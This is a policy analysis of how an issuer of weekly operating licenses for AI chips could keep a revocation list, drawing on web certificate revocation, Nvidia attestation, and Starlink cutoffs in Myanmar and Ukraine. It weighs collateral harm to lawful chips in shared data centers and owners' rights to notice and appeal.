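In Petrie's design, the issuer refuses a chip by leaving its device ID out of the next batch of licenses. To do this reliably every week, the issuer needs a revocation list that records which chips to leave out and why. Petrie does not specify a format for this list. The nearest model is the revocation lists that issuers of website certificates have kept for decades. Those issuers have published their rules and some of their failures.

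### What an entry needs

A workable entry for a chip would have at least six fields:

- the device ID
- the status, which is held, refused or reinstated
- the date of the decision
- the body that made it
- a reason code, meaning a short standard label such as "missing from inventory"
- the date by which someone must review the decision

The status should also show whether a held chip gets one-day licenses or none. For a hold, the review date is the end of the 14-day limit. The name of the deciding body shows an owner where to go to correct a mistake.

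Suppose a chip in a Malaysian data center stops answering location checks and its owner can't explain why. Three bodies sign licenses jointly, and any two can approve or refuse a renewal. The chip's entries might look like this:

| Date | Status | Deciding body | Reason | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Held, one-day licenses | Auditing body | No answer to location checks | March 16 |
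| March 9 | Held, no licenses | Auditing body | Missing from full inventory | March 23 |
| March 23 | Refused | BIS and auditing body | Missing, no repair or disposal record | September 23 |
| April 14 | Reinstated | Auditing body and host government | Found with a lawful owner | None |

In this example, a technician had sent the chip away for repair and lost the paperwork. The repair firm lawfully sold it to another data center, which installed it on April 9 and requested a license, but the revocation list blocked the request. The new owner then produced the repair firm's invoice, and an inspector watched the chip sign a challenge. At $50 a day, the five lost days cost the new owner $250.

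The issuer should add a new entry to the list for each decision and keep the earlier entries. If the same chip is reported missing again, staff can then see whether the last report was due to a paperwork error.

### The web's experience

A web certificate is a signed file confirming that a public key belongs to a website. If a thief copies the site's private key, the organization that issued the certificate, known as a certificate authority, has to revoke the certificate before it expires. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), published as RFC 5280, sets out the standard method. The authority regularly signs and publishes a list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, with the date of each revocation.

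An entry can also have a reason code and an "invalidity date", the date the certificate is known or suspected to have become invalid. This can be earlier than the revocation date. For a chip, it would be the suspected date of diversion. This would be a useful seventh field, because investigators need to know which owner had the chip on that date.

The reason codes in RFC 5280 include "certificate hold", which the authority can later lift. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, notes that the rules for public websites forbid it. A website has little need for a hold because it can get a new certificate with a new serial number within minutes. Holds would be much more useful to a license issuer because a chip can't get a new device ID.

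The main weakness of revocation lists is that a browser without the latest list still treats a newly revoked certificate as valid. If the authority publishes weekly, a revocation can take a week to reach the browser. Online status checks were meant to be faster. The browser queries the authority about a single certificate and gets a signed answer immediately.

Browsers often ignored these checks. They tended to load a site even when the status server didn't answer, because otherwise a broken server would take many working sites offline. An attacker who could intercept the connection could usually block the check too. Some certificates required browsers to get an answer, but Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that site owners disliked depending on a server they didn't control. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* concludes that online checks were not "making anyone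 more secure".

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, was answering about 12 billion status requests a day when it decided to end the service. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gives privacy as the main reason, since each request showed Let's Encrypt which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. It had also offered revocation lists since 2022, and these became its only method when it shut down its status servers in August 2025.

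Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Let's Encrypt now offers some certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. heise online's *Let's Encrypt* explains that, because these certificates expire so soon, they do not point browsers to a revocation list or a status server. The maximum lifetime for public web certificates will fall to 47 days by 2029, according to a reply in the forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*.

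A weekly operating license works much like a six-day certificate. Only the issuer reads the revocation list, just before signing each new license, so a smuggler gains nothing by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The workload is also small. If 20 million chips had weekly licenses, the issuer would receive about 33 requests a second, compared with the 140,000 a second that Let's Encrypt was handling.

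The drawback is the one that site owners objected to, which is having to depend on a server that someone else runs.

### Chips nobody has heard of

An issuer could keep a list of barred chips and renew all the others, or keep a list of approved chips and renew only those. A chip with an unfamiliar device ID would get a license under the first method but not the second.

A chip with no sales record would keep running under a barred list and stop under an approved list, and either result could be wrong. The chip might be new, with its record still on the way, or it might have left a warehouse unrecorded. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's count of chips bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If an issuer had relied on that count, a barred list would have let all 50,000 run, and an approved list would have stopped them all, including any that were lawful.

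The web had a serious failure of this kind in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. One was for Google's websites. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, reports that this certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's records. DigiNotar's status server used a barred list, so it normally answered "good" for an unknown certificate. Before DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, about 300,000 internet addresses had requested its status, more than 99% of them in Iran. Those users' email may have been intercepted.

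On September 1, DigiNotar switched its server to answer "revoked" for every serial number it didn't recognize. Rublik (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, quotes security researcher Peter Gutmann as saying that an approved list would have prevented the problem, since nobody can revoke a certificate they don't know exists. But an approved list depends on accurate records, and Gutmann (2011) remarks in *Fixing Revocation, security policy* that certificate authorities merely "thought" they knew everything they had issued.

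The current standard for status checks, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), lets a server answer "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" does not necessarily mean that the authority ever issued the certificate. "Unknown" means that the server can't determine the certificate's status, so the browser may try another source. The standard also lets a server answer "revoked" for a certificate with no record of issue. In a Mozilla discussion of whether Firefox should support this, one commenter objected that it would encourage authorities to run unreliable servers that reject brand-new certificates.

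A license issuer could also treat "unknown" as a separate case. The chip would sign a challenge to prove that it is genuine, then get one-day licenses for up to 14 days while the owner sent purchase records. This would keep lawful new chips working and give diverted ones two more weeks at most. The issuer should also look for patterns in these requests, as DigiNotar's investigators did with unknown serial numbers. For example, two hundred unfamiliar chips at one address would be worth investigating.

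Petrie's design is closer to an approved list, because the regulator checks that an owner is authorized before signing anything. The issuer would still need the revocation list to record why it stopped renewing a chip it had once approved.

### Chips, shipments and companies

An issuer that doesn't yet know which chips are involved could list a whole shipment or company, but it would make different mistakes:

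| What the entry covers | Chips it could wrongly stop | Diverted chips it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | A chip that outdated records place in the wrong server | Its replacement, and any chip not yet identified |
| One shipment | Chips from the shipment that stayed at the approved site | Chips from other orders |
| One company | Chips at its lawful sites, or at another company with a similar name | Chips bought through a front company |

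A company entry also covers chips that the company buys later, but it is the easiest to evade, because a smuggler can register a new company in days but can't change a device ID. Names also cause errors, since one Chinese company name can have several English spellings.

A revocation list entry that covers a whole company has a precedent on the web. Certificate authorities sign most website certificates with an intermediate certificate, and Mozilla treats everything signed with a revoked intermediate as revoked. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether. This protected users from fraudulent certificates that nobody had found, but it also disrupted lawful websites, including some of the Dutch government's.

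The safest approach is probably to list revoked chips individually and use shipments and companies only to place holds. An entry for a shipment would put all its device IDs on hold, and inspectors would release each chip once the owner showed it to them. After 14 days, keeping a chip on hold would require a reason specific to that chip.

### Size and filters

The list would be small. An entry could fit in 32 bytes, with 16 for the device ID, 12 for three dates and 4 for the status, deciding body and reason. The review date and the suspected date of diversion would be two of the three dates. If the issuer listed 660,000 chips, the number of H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate of smuggling into China:

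660,000 × 32 bytes = 21,120,000 bytes ≈ 21 MB

A list of 20 million approved chips would take up only 640 MB. Certificate systems already handle larger numbers. IETF's *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* refers to some with hundreds of millions of certificates.

An issuer could make the list smaller still with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each listed device ID, the issuer uses several formulas to calculate positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To check a chip, the issuer calculates its positions the same way and looks at those bits. If any is 0, the chip is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, the chip is probably listed, but other chips' entries may have set those bits.

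For a false-match rate f, the best possible Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) bits per entry. At 1%, that is 9.6 bits per entry, or 0.8 MB for the whole list. But if the issuer refused every match, it would wrongly stop 1% of lawful chips, and the same chips would fail every week until the issuer rebuilt the filter.

The issuer can avoid this by checking every match against the full list. The filter never misses a listed chip, so the issuer could renew the 99% of lawful chips that don't match without a second check. It could also use a larger filter, since a false-match rate of one in a billion takes only 3.6 MB. But an issuer with a 21 MB list has little reason to use a filter.

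### Agreement among issuers

If several countries issued licenses separately, an owner refused by one could apply to another. Suppose two issuers exchange lists at midnight. If one refuses a chip at 9 a.m., the owner could get a weekly license from the other at noon and run the chip for another week. To prevent this, each chip could have one designated issuer, or every issuer could check the others' current lists before signing.

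Under RFC 5280, a shared revocation list can cover certificates from several authorities and identify which authority issued each one. Each list has a higher number than the last, so everyone can tell which is newest, and gives the date by which the next will be issued. If that date passed with no new list, a license issuer would know that its copy was out of date and could issue one-day licenses until the update arrived.

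Issuers would also need to use reason codes consistently. According to Entrust's *Use of CRL Reason Codes Updated* (2023), RFC 5280 defined the codes but left each certificate authority to choose among them, and the results were inconsistent. An industry body of certificate authorities and browser makers eventually had to agree on common rules. For chips, the difference between "missing" and "found in a forbidden place" could determine whether another issuer imposes a hold or a permanent refusal.

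### Nvidia's existing certificates

Nvidia already has a system for revoking the certificates that confirm its chips' identities. Its service for checking the certificates' status has covered H100s since July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. A sample response from the service in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day.

A chip fails attestation if Nvidia has revoked its certificate. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. The service has separate error codes for "revoked" and "unknown". Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a field for the revocation reason and a warning for certificates on hold. Users can choose to accept a certificate on hold, but this option is off by default, and Nvidia describes it only for driver and firmware files, not for the chips' own certificates.

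A chip that fails attestation can still compute. The failure matters to a customer who wants proof that a rented chip is genuine, such as a bank with confidential data. A company training its own models on smuggled chips can skip the check.

A license issuer should keep its revocation list separate from Nvidia's. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of every missing chip, a chip that later turned up would fail attestation when an inspector tried to verify its identity. Nvidia should still revoke the certificate of a chip whose secret key someone has extracted, because a signed answer would no longer prove the chip's identity.

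Nvidia's system has also produced false alarms. Some of its chips can permanently switch off a faulty part of their memory and keep working, but this changes the measurements that attestation checks. According to an Nvidia advisory, older drivers don't recognize the change, so a healthy chip can fail the check. An issuer should record which part of the check failed, because a measurement mismatch doesn't show where a chip is or who owns it.

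### Used chips

Someone buying a used chip needs to know whether the issuer will keep licensing it. To find out, the buyer should ask the issuer for a random challenge, have the chip sign it, and send back the signed challenge. The issuer would then report the chip's status. The signature is needed because a dishonest seller could copy a lawful chip's device ID onto another chip's label.

A chip with a clean status may still have been diverted without the issuer knowing, or the buyer may not be authorized to own it. A more useful check would be for the issuer to confirm that it would license that chip to that buyer, with the confirmation valid for perhaps 14 days. If evidence against the seller emerged later, the issuer could start the new owner on one-day licenses instead of stopping the chip.

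Small traders would need access to these checks too. Nvidia gave notice that its attestation services would require an account and an access key from August 15, 2025. A similar rule for license checks could shut out small repair firms. Requiring the chip's own signature would prevent more misuse than requiring an account, because only someone with access to the chip could check its license.

Registers of stolen phones show how a revocation list can fail. Every phone has an identifying number, the IMEI, and mobile networks can refuse service to phones on a shared barred list, but this works only where networks use the list. In October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police said that one gang was suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China, where many networks don't check the list. Operating licenses would not have this gap, because a chip in China would need a license from the same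 issuer as a chip in Malaysia.

Revocation lists are also less reliable when ID numbers can be copied. In 2020, police in Meerut, India, found more than 13,000 phones with the same IMEI, the number that is supposed to identify a single phone. Blocking that number would have cut off all of them. A chip's device ID is harder to copy if the chip has to prove it with a secret key, although someone who extracted the key could still copy the identity.

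Phone registers also depend on honest reports. A seller can report a phone stolen after selling it, perhaps to claim insurance, and leave the buyer with a blocked phone. The same could happen with chips, so an issuer should ask for proof of ownership before acting on a theft report. Turkey also uses a list of approved phones, and blocks phones brought from abroad if nobody registers them within 120 days. This catches unregistered imports, but it can cut off a lawful owner who misses the deadline.

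### Confidentiality and tamper-evident logs

A fully public list could reveal which companies were under investigation and roughly how many chips they had. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that companies may worry about their trade secrets. Even if it published nothing, the issuer would learn every week which chips were in use. Let's Encrypt raised a similar concern about status checks, since a government could legally compel a certificate authority to collect data it would prefer not to keep.

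The issuer could publish only the totals for each status and reason, show owners the full entries for their own chips, and keep the evidence in a separate file. Device IDs should be random, because an outsider who knew one sequential ID from a shipment could guess the others and look for them in a leaked list. Reason codes should describe what investigators found, not how they found it. If only three employees knew about a shipment, a code for "informant" could expose the one who reported it.

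Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to notice if someone changes the list. Prins found signs of deleted log entries on some of DigiNotar's servers. A tamper-evident log would make such changes detectable. The issuer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each entry and combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. Changing any entry would change that final hash, so if the issuer publishes it every day, anyone who saved an earlier hash can check whether the old entries are intact.

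An owner could check one entry without seeing anyone else's. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. An official could no longer backdate a hold or delete a refusal unnoticed, though the log would not show whether the original decision was right.

The log should include both the licenses the issuer signs and the ones it refuses. If a chip's attestation report then contains a license missing from the log, someone probably forged that license with a stolen key.

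## Effects on legitimate chips in the same data center

Even if an issuer's revocation list is perfectly accurate, revoking licenses could interrupt work on chips that are not on the list, because chips in a data center share servers, racks and jobs. How much lawful work stops depends mainly on how the diverted chips reached the data center and on whether the issuer refuses licenses to individual chips or to larger units.

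### How lawful and diverted chips come to share a site

Data centers often buy from more than one seller. An operator in a hurry might order 800 servers from an authorized dealer and another 100 from a reseller that diverted them from a different buyer. A Chinese data center could hold licensed H200s alongside smuggled B200s.

Buying used parts can also mix diverted chips with lawful ones, on a smaller scale. At the 0.45% replacement rate from the supercomputing study, a data center with 7,200 chips would replace about 32 a year. If the operator bought spares from a used-equipment dealer, it could unknowingly install a diverted chip in a server with seven lawful ones.

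Several companies may also rent space in one building, where the landlord supplies power and cooling and each tenant installs its own chips. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, rented 18 megawatts from DayOne Data Centers, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Nvidia's newest 72-chip racks draw roughly 140 kilowatts each, so 18 megawatts could supply almost 130 racks, or about 9,000 chips. DayOne's other tenants may have no connection to Megaspeed.

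Cloud customers share the chips themselves, renting computing power from the chips' owner, and may never learn which chips run their work. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal Megaspeed records, reviewed by Reuters, that show how large these contracts can be. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power and involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records do not show hardware reaching China or name the end users, so an issuer with the same records would know how many systems it was stopping but not which customers would be affected.

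A data center's landlord, chip operator and customer can be three different companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, Malaysia. YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia chips and says it complies with US trade controls, according to *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (SoyaCincau, 2026).

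Stopping a company's chips can also hurt its lenders. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral, according to a Financial Times report cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). If an issuer stopped Speedmatrix's chips, that collateral would lose much of its value.

### Why stopping one chip can idle others

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that training a leading model requires very fast links between chips. In the usual method, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips combine their results before any of them starts the next step. If one chip stops, the others wait for its result until the software times out, and the job restarts from its last saved copy without the missing chip.

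Large operators are used to interruptions. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Hardware faults caused most of them. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because Meta's software found faults and restarted the job quickly. A smaller operator without such software or spare servers would lose more training time.

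A company that serves a finished model to customers is less exposed because it usually runs many copies of the model, each on its own small group of chips. If one chip stops, only the copy using it is disabled, and the other copies can take over its requests if they have spare capacity.

### How far the harm spreads

Suppose a data center has 7,200 chips and 5% of them, or 360, were diverted. If the diverted chips are scattered at random, the share of servers or racks that contain at least one is:

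1 − (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>

where d is the diverted share and n is the number of chips in each server or rack.

- eight-chip servers affected = 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 34%
- 72-chip racks affected = 1 − 0.95<sup>72</sup> ≈ 97.5%

If the site uses eight-chip servers, about 303 of its 900 servers contain a diverted chip, and about 2,060 lawful chips share a server with one. If it uses 72-chip racks, about 6,660 of its 6,840 lawful chips share a rack with a diverted chip.

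The result is very different if the diverted chips arrived as whole servers or racks. The 360 chips would then fill exactly 45 servers or five racks, and no lawful chip would share a unit with them:

| Share of chips diverted | Eight-chip servers affected, random scatter | 72-chip racks affected, random scatter | Servers or racks affected, whole units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% | 0.1% |
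| 1% | 8% | 52% | 1% |
| 5% | 34% | 97.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10% |

Whole units are probably much more common. The Super Micro and Taiwanese prosecutions concern complete servers, and Megaspeed's contracts with Apex give quantities in complete systems. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a data center in China had a GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips into one system. Alice Huang is Megaspeed's former chief executive.

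Random scatter is more likely to come from repairs, which involve fewer chips. Over five years, the 7,200-chip site would replace about 160. If a tenth of those were diverted, 16 chips would be involved, or 0.2% of the site. But with 72 chips per rack, 16 scattered chips would affect about 15 of the site's 100 racks.

Whole-unit diversion can still interrupt lawful jobs that span many servers. If 5% of the servers were diverted, a job on 32 randomly chosen servers has an 81% chance of including at least one diverted server. When that server stops, the job fails once and restarts on other servers.

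Scattered chips would cause more trouble if they stopped one by one. With weekly licenses, the licenses for the 360 chips would expire at different times over the seven days after a refusal. If the operator removed each server after its first failure, a job that used the whole site would fail about 43 times a day. If each restart took 15 minutes, the job would lose almost 11 hours a day.

The issuer can prevent most of this by sending the operator the list of refused chips, so that the operator can remove all 303 servers in a single restart. A dishonest operator might use the warning to hide the chips, but the chips would still stop working within a week unless the operator had stored spare licenses.

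Much of the remaining harm is also temporary. A server with one stopped chip can often run smaller jobs on the other seven. Technicians could take out the 360 diverted chips and regroup the lawful ones, which would fill 855 of the 900 servers. Refitting 303 servers at 20 a day would take about 15 days. Regrouping is harder in the newest racks, where several chips share a board and technicians may have to replace the whole board.

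### Refusing by chip, rack, site or company

An issuer could refuse only the diverted chips, or it could refuse everything in the same rack, at the same site or under the same owner. Suppose a company has three sites of 7,200 chips each, all in 72-chip racks, and the 360 diverted chips are at one of them:

| What the issuer refuses | Lawful chips refused, random scatter | Lawful chips refused, five whole racks |
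|---|---|---|
| Only the diverted chips | 0 | 0 |
| Every rack with a diverted chip | About 6,660 | 0 |
| The whole site | 6,840 | 6,840 |
| Every chip the company owns | 21,240 | 21,240 |

If the diverted chips were scattered randomly across the racks, refusing licenses only to those chips would still interrupt work in nearly every rack, but the operator could then start to restore the interrupted work. If the issuer refused licenses to whole racks, the lawful chips in them would stay off however the operator rearranged them.

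Wider refusal is hard to justify when the issuer knows which chips were diverted, because it costs lawful users more and stops no additional diverted chips. When the issuer doesn't know, the choice depends on the diverted share. If each lawful chip earns $50 a day, a site-wide refusal costs lawful users $342,000 a day, or $950 for each of the 360 diverted chips. It therefore makes sense only if each diverted chip does more than $950 of harm a day. For a company-wide refusal, the threshold is $2,950.

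In the Taiwanese case, by contrast, 74 of 130 servers allegedly went to China. If nobody could tell which ones, stopping all 130 would be worthwhile when each diverted chip did more than about $38 of harm a day. Stopping every chip is therefore reasonable for a suspicious order, but rarely for a large site with a few diverted chips.

Remote use doesn't fit this scheme well, because there may be no particular set of diverted chips. If a site without a license rented 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies, it would be about 240 over the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, but no specific 240 chips would be the excess. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Separation would also help a license issuer, which could then refuse licenses only for the chips set aside for those customers.

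### A company-wide listing in practice

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List. AsiaOne reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. The listing also covered Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing.

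An Entity List designation restricts new purchases but does not switch off existing chips. It still affected Megaspeed's landlords almost at once. DayOne began contacting its lenders on November 24 and told banks it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times.

The Malaysian government also acted within a day, saying it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

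These reactions could make diverted chips harder to find. A tenant that loses its space has to move its servers, and some of them could easily disappear during the move. A license issuer that wanted to inspect Speedmatrix's chips would prefer them to stay in place until inspectors had checked each one. It could ask the landlord to wait, and issue one-day licenses for the chips in the meantime.

### The case for stopping more than the diverted chips

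Supporters of wider refusal can argue that if an issuer backed down whenever a refusal would interrupt lawful work, smugglers could protect diverted chips by putting one in every rack. This is a good reason to refuse diverted chips despite the side effects, but it does not show that the issuer should also refuse the lawful ones, since refusing only the diverted chips already removes that protection.

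A stronger argument is that an operator who knowingly mixed diverted chips with lawful ones has probably also given false inventories, so its claims about the rest of the site are unreliable. Investigators who found 360 diverted chips might have missed hundreds more. The issuer could then put the whole site on hold and release each chip once it signed a challenge and matched a sales record.

The issuer would need evidence that the operator knew about the diversion. Altered serial numbers or two sets of invoices would be good evidence, but three diverted spares from a used-parts dealer would not. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate customers is also relevant, because clear records of who used which chips make an operator's account easier to check.

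Extending refusal to an operator's lawful chips might also deter smuggling. If investigators detect only a quarter of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median guess, an operator that risks losing only the diverted chips may find the risk worth taking. Wider refusal would give it more to lose, but a fine could do the same without stopping anyone else's work.

### Tenants, essential services and host countries

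Most of the harm from a site-wide refusal would fall on people who had no part in the diversion. Suppose a hospital group rents 16 chips at the 7,200-chip site to help read medical scans. The group did not choose the site's suppliers and cannot inspect their invoices. If the issuer stopped all the site's chips, the group would need another provider within days and might not be able to move patient data abroad.

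Stopping those 16 chips would achieve very little, because they do 224 chip-days of work in a two-week hold, compared with about 100,000 for the whole site. If they were not diverted, the issuer could keep renewing their licenses at almost no risk.

Host countries would also object. Malaysia has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in a group of Southeast Asian countries that also includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte reported in Hürriyet Daily News. If the US shut down an entire Malaysian site, it could look like an attack on the country's data center industry, especially if local banks or public services used the site.

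The US already pressures host governments. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's fast response to the Entity List shows that pressure can produce cooperation. But Malaysia only advised landlords to drop seven companies. It might be less willing to help inspectors if the US could also stop lawful Malaysian chips.

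### Starlink in Myanmar

The closest real cases involve terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX can disable individual terminals by ID number, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. Terminals do not depend on their neighbors the way chips in a training job do, so these cases are more useful for judging targeting errors than knock-on failures.

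In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits in Myanmar "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'", compounds from which criminals defraud people online. The announcement came after the press had reported on the kits and soldiers had raided one compound, KK Park, and seized 30 of them, according to Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025).

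SpaceX apparently chose which terminals to disable at least partly by location, but it did not explain how close a terminal had to be to a scam compound or what other evidence it used. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was also unclear when the terminals went offline.

SpaceX does not appear to have published how many people it cut off by mistake or whether it restored anyone's service. Some mistakes seem likely, because clinics, aid groups and residents have turned to Starlink in parts of Myanmar where the army has repeatedly shut down ordinary internet access. If 5% of the 2,500 terminals belonged to such users, SpaceX would have cut off 125 terminals by mistake. Those users would have had a weak basis for complaint, since Starlink has no license to operate in Myanmar.

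The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that in November 2025 the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for Starlink terminals used in scam compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable service to those specific devices. A chip license issuer should take a similar approach and name specific chips. Being near a diverted chip is especially weak evidence of diversion in a shared data center, where a lawful tenant's rack may stand a meter away.

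### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine could not easily identify the terminals it wanted to stop. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian forces had obtained theirs through third countries and registered them to front men, and by late 2025 they were attaching them to drones that could hit targets up to 80 km behind the front. Many diverted chips also have plausible paperwork.

The Ukrainian government therefore introduced a list of approved terminals, and the Ministry of Defence announced in *Countering russian drones* that no others would work in the country. Soldiers registered their terminals through their units, civilians at public service centers, and companies through a government website. SpaceX then blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on the list.

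The first version of the list included terminals submitted by the end of February 3, 2026. By February 5, the defense minister said the Russian terminals were blocked. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian communications had suffered and attacks had declined in some areas. Ukraine had an interest in reporting success, but the account is plausible.

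The block also cut off lawful users who had not registered in time, including Ukrainian soldiers with private terminals, as an adviser to the minister acknowledged in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. The government did not say how many. It updated the whitelist once a day, and the Ministry of Defence told users in *How to complete Starlink verification* to allow up to 48 hours after submitting their details.

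Some lawful users probably waited longer because they had to register first. Power cuts had overloaded the service centers, where queues formed early in the morning. The website for companies was not ready when the block began, and users could not check whether their terminal was on the list. The ministry called the appeals procedure a security matter and promised details later.

Ukraine had good reason to hurry because the terminals were guiding drones, but a chip issuer would usually have more time. If a similar switch stopped all 7,200 chips at a site for 48 hours, the owner would lose $720,000 at $50 per chip per day. The issuer could avoid most of this loss by opening registration months before the switch, letting owners check their status, and giving unregistered chips one-day licenses during the first weeks.

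### Limiting the harm

Even when the issuer is sure that certain chips were diverted, it may want to give lawful users time to move their work. Letting the 360 chips run for 14 more days would allow 5,040 chip-days of computing. In the earlier example, 2,000 diverted chips did 150,000 chip-days of work before they stopped, about 30 times as much. The extra computing seems acceptable if the chips are serving a hospital, but allowing it would be a poor choice if the suspected smuggler were still using them.

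A chip cannot distinguish one tenant's work from another's, so the issuer would have to rely on the operator to reserve the extra time for the right tenants. An honest operator that bought the chips without knowing they were diverted could probably do this. If the operator is suspect, the issuer could offer to help the tenants move but give the diverted chips no extra time.

Replacement chips would help an honest operator recover. A Malaysian site now usually needs a US export license to import them, and waiting for one could take longer than moving the work. BIS could give priority to applications that replace refused chips one for one, on condition that the operator hands over the old ones. (Who should pay for them is a question of compensation.)

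Some services may need a longer exemption. The main precedent is from May 2019, when the US put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Four days later, a 90-day temporary general license took effect. The US Department of Commerce (2019) said the license would give operators that relied on Huawei equipment "time to make other arrangements", and mentioned existing phone users and rural broadband networks.

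The narrow license allowed transactions needed to maintain existing networks, including software updates, but only under contracts signed by May 16, the date of the listing. It also allowed support for existing phones. In August 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) began requiring exporters to get a certification statement from the Huawei company involved before using the license. Users also had to keep records for inspection (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Temporary General License*, 2019).

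An exemption could cover named chips that already served an essential user on the day of the refusal, but not new customers or additional chips. The operator would have to keep records of the exempted chips' use.

The Huawei license also shows how hard such exemptions are to end. BIS extended it from August to November 2019 and then several more times. One extension gave rural carriers another 45 days to find alternatives, according to the US Department of Commerce. The license, originally issued for 90 days, expired in August 2020 after almost 15 months.

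BIS used shorter periods in its November 2026 rule. It allowed 90 days for data centers already serving covered customers, and Morrison Foerster notes that it also allowed 30 days for certain shipments already on their way.

A license issuer could make an exemption easier to end by shrinking it in stages. For example, it could renew all 360 diverted chips in the first month, 240 in the second, 120 in the third and none after that. This would allow 21,600 chip-days of computing, compared with 32,400 under a flat 90-day exemption, and the operator would have to start moving work within the first month.

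## Notice, hearing and appeal for owners

When an issuer refuses to renew a license, the owner keeps the chip but can no longer use it. Lenders, customers and sellers can lose money too, and many of them will not have known about the diversion.

### Who loses what

Revoking a license may not hurt a smuggler who has already sold the chips, but a company that still holds them can no longer use them. That company should have a chance to reply, because the issuer may have accused the wrong one.

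A buyer in good faith usually loses the most. Many diverted chips come from dealers who paid for them and broke only the export rules, so the next buyer may own the chips outright and still be unable to run them. Someone who buys from a thief, by contrast, generally doesn't own the goods under US commercial law. BIS's November 2026 rule can also reach good-faith buyers because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it covers later transfers and changes of use even if the person holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

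Speedmatrix's case suggests that lenders can lose most of their collateral. The loans can be large. In 2023, the US cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. A leasing company would lose its rent as well.

A cloud tenant's legal position is weak because it loses a service rather than property. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government ended their home's public funding, because the harm to them was indirect. A court would probably rule the same way on a tenant whose cloud provider's chips stop working.

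The original exporter should get a copy of the notice even though it no longer owns the chips. The main reason is that its shipping records link the order to the device IDs, so it can spot a wrong serial number. Its customers may also sue it.

### Whether the hearing must come first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government from depriving anyone of property without "due process of law". The chip is property, but the government could argue that its owner never had a right to the next license. The strength of that argument would depend on how the rules are written. An owner has little to rely on if the issuer may renew the license at its discretion, but has a much better claim if the issuer must renew unless it proves diversion.

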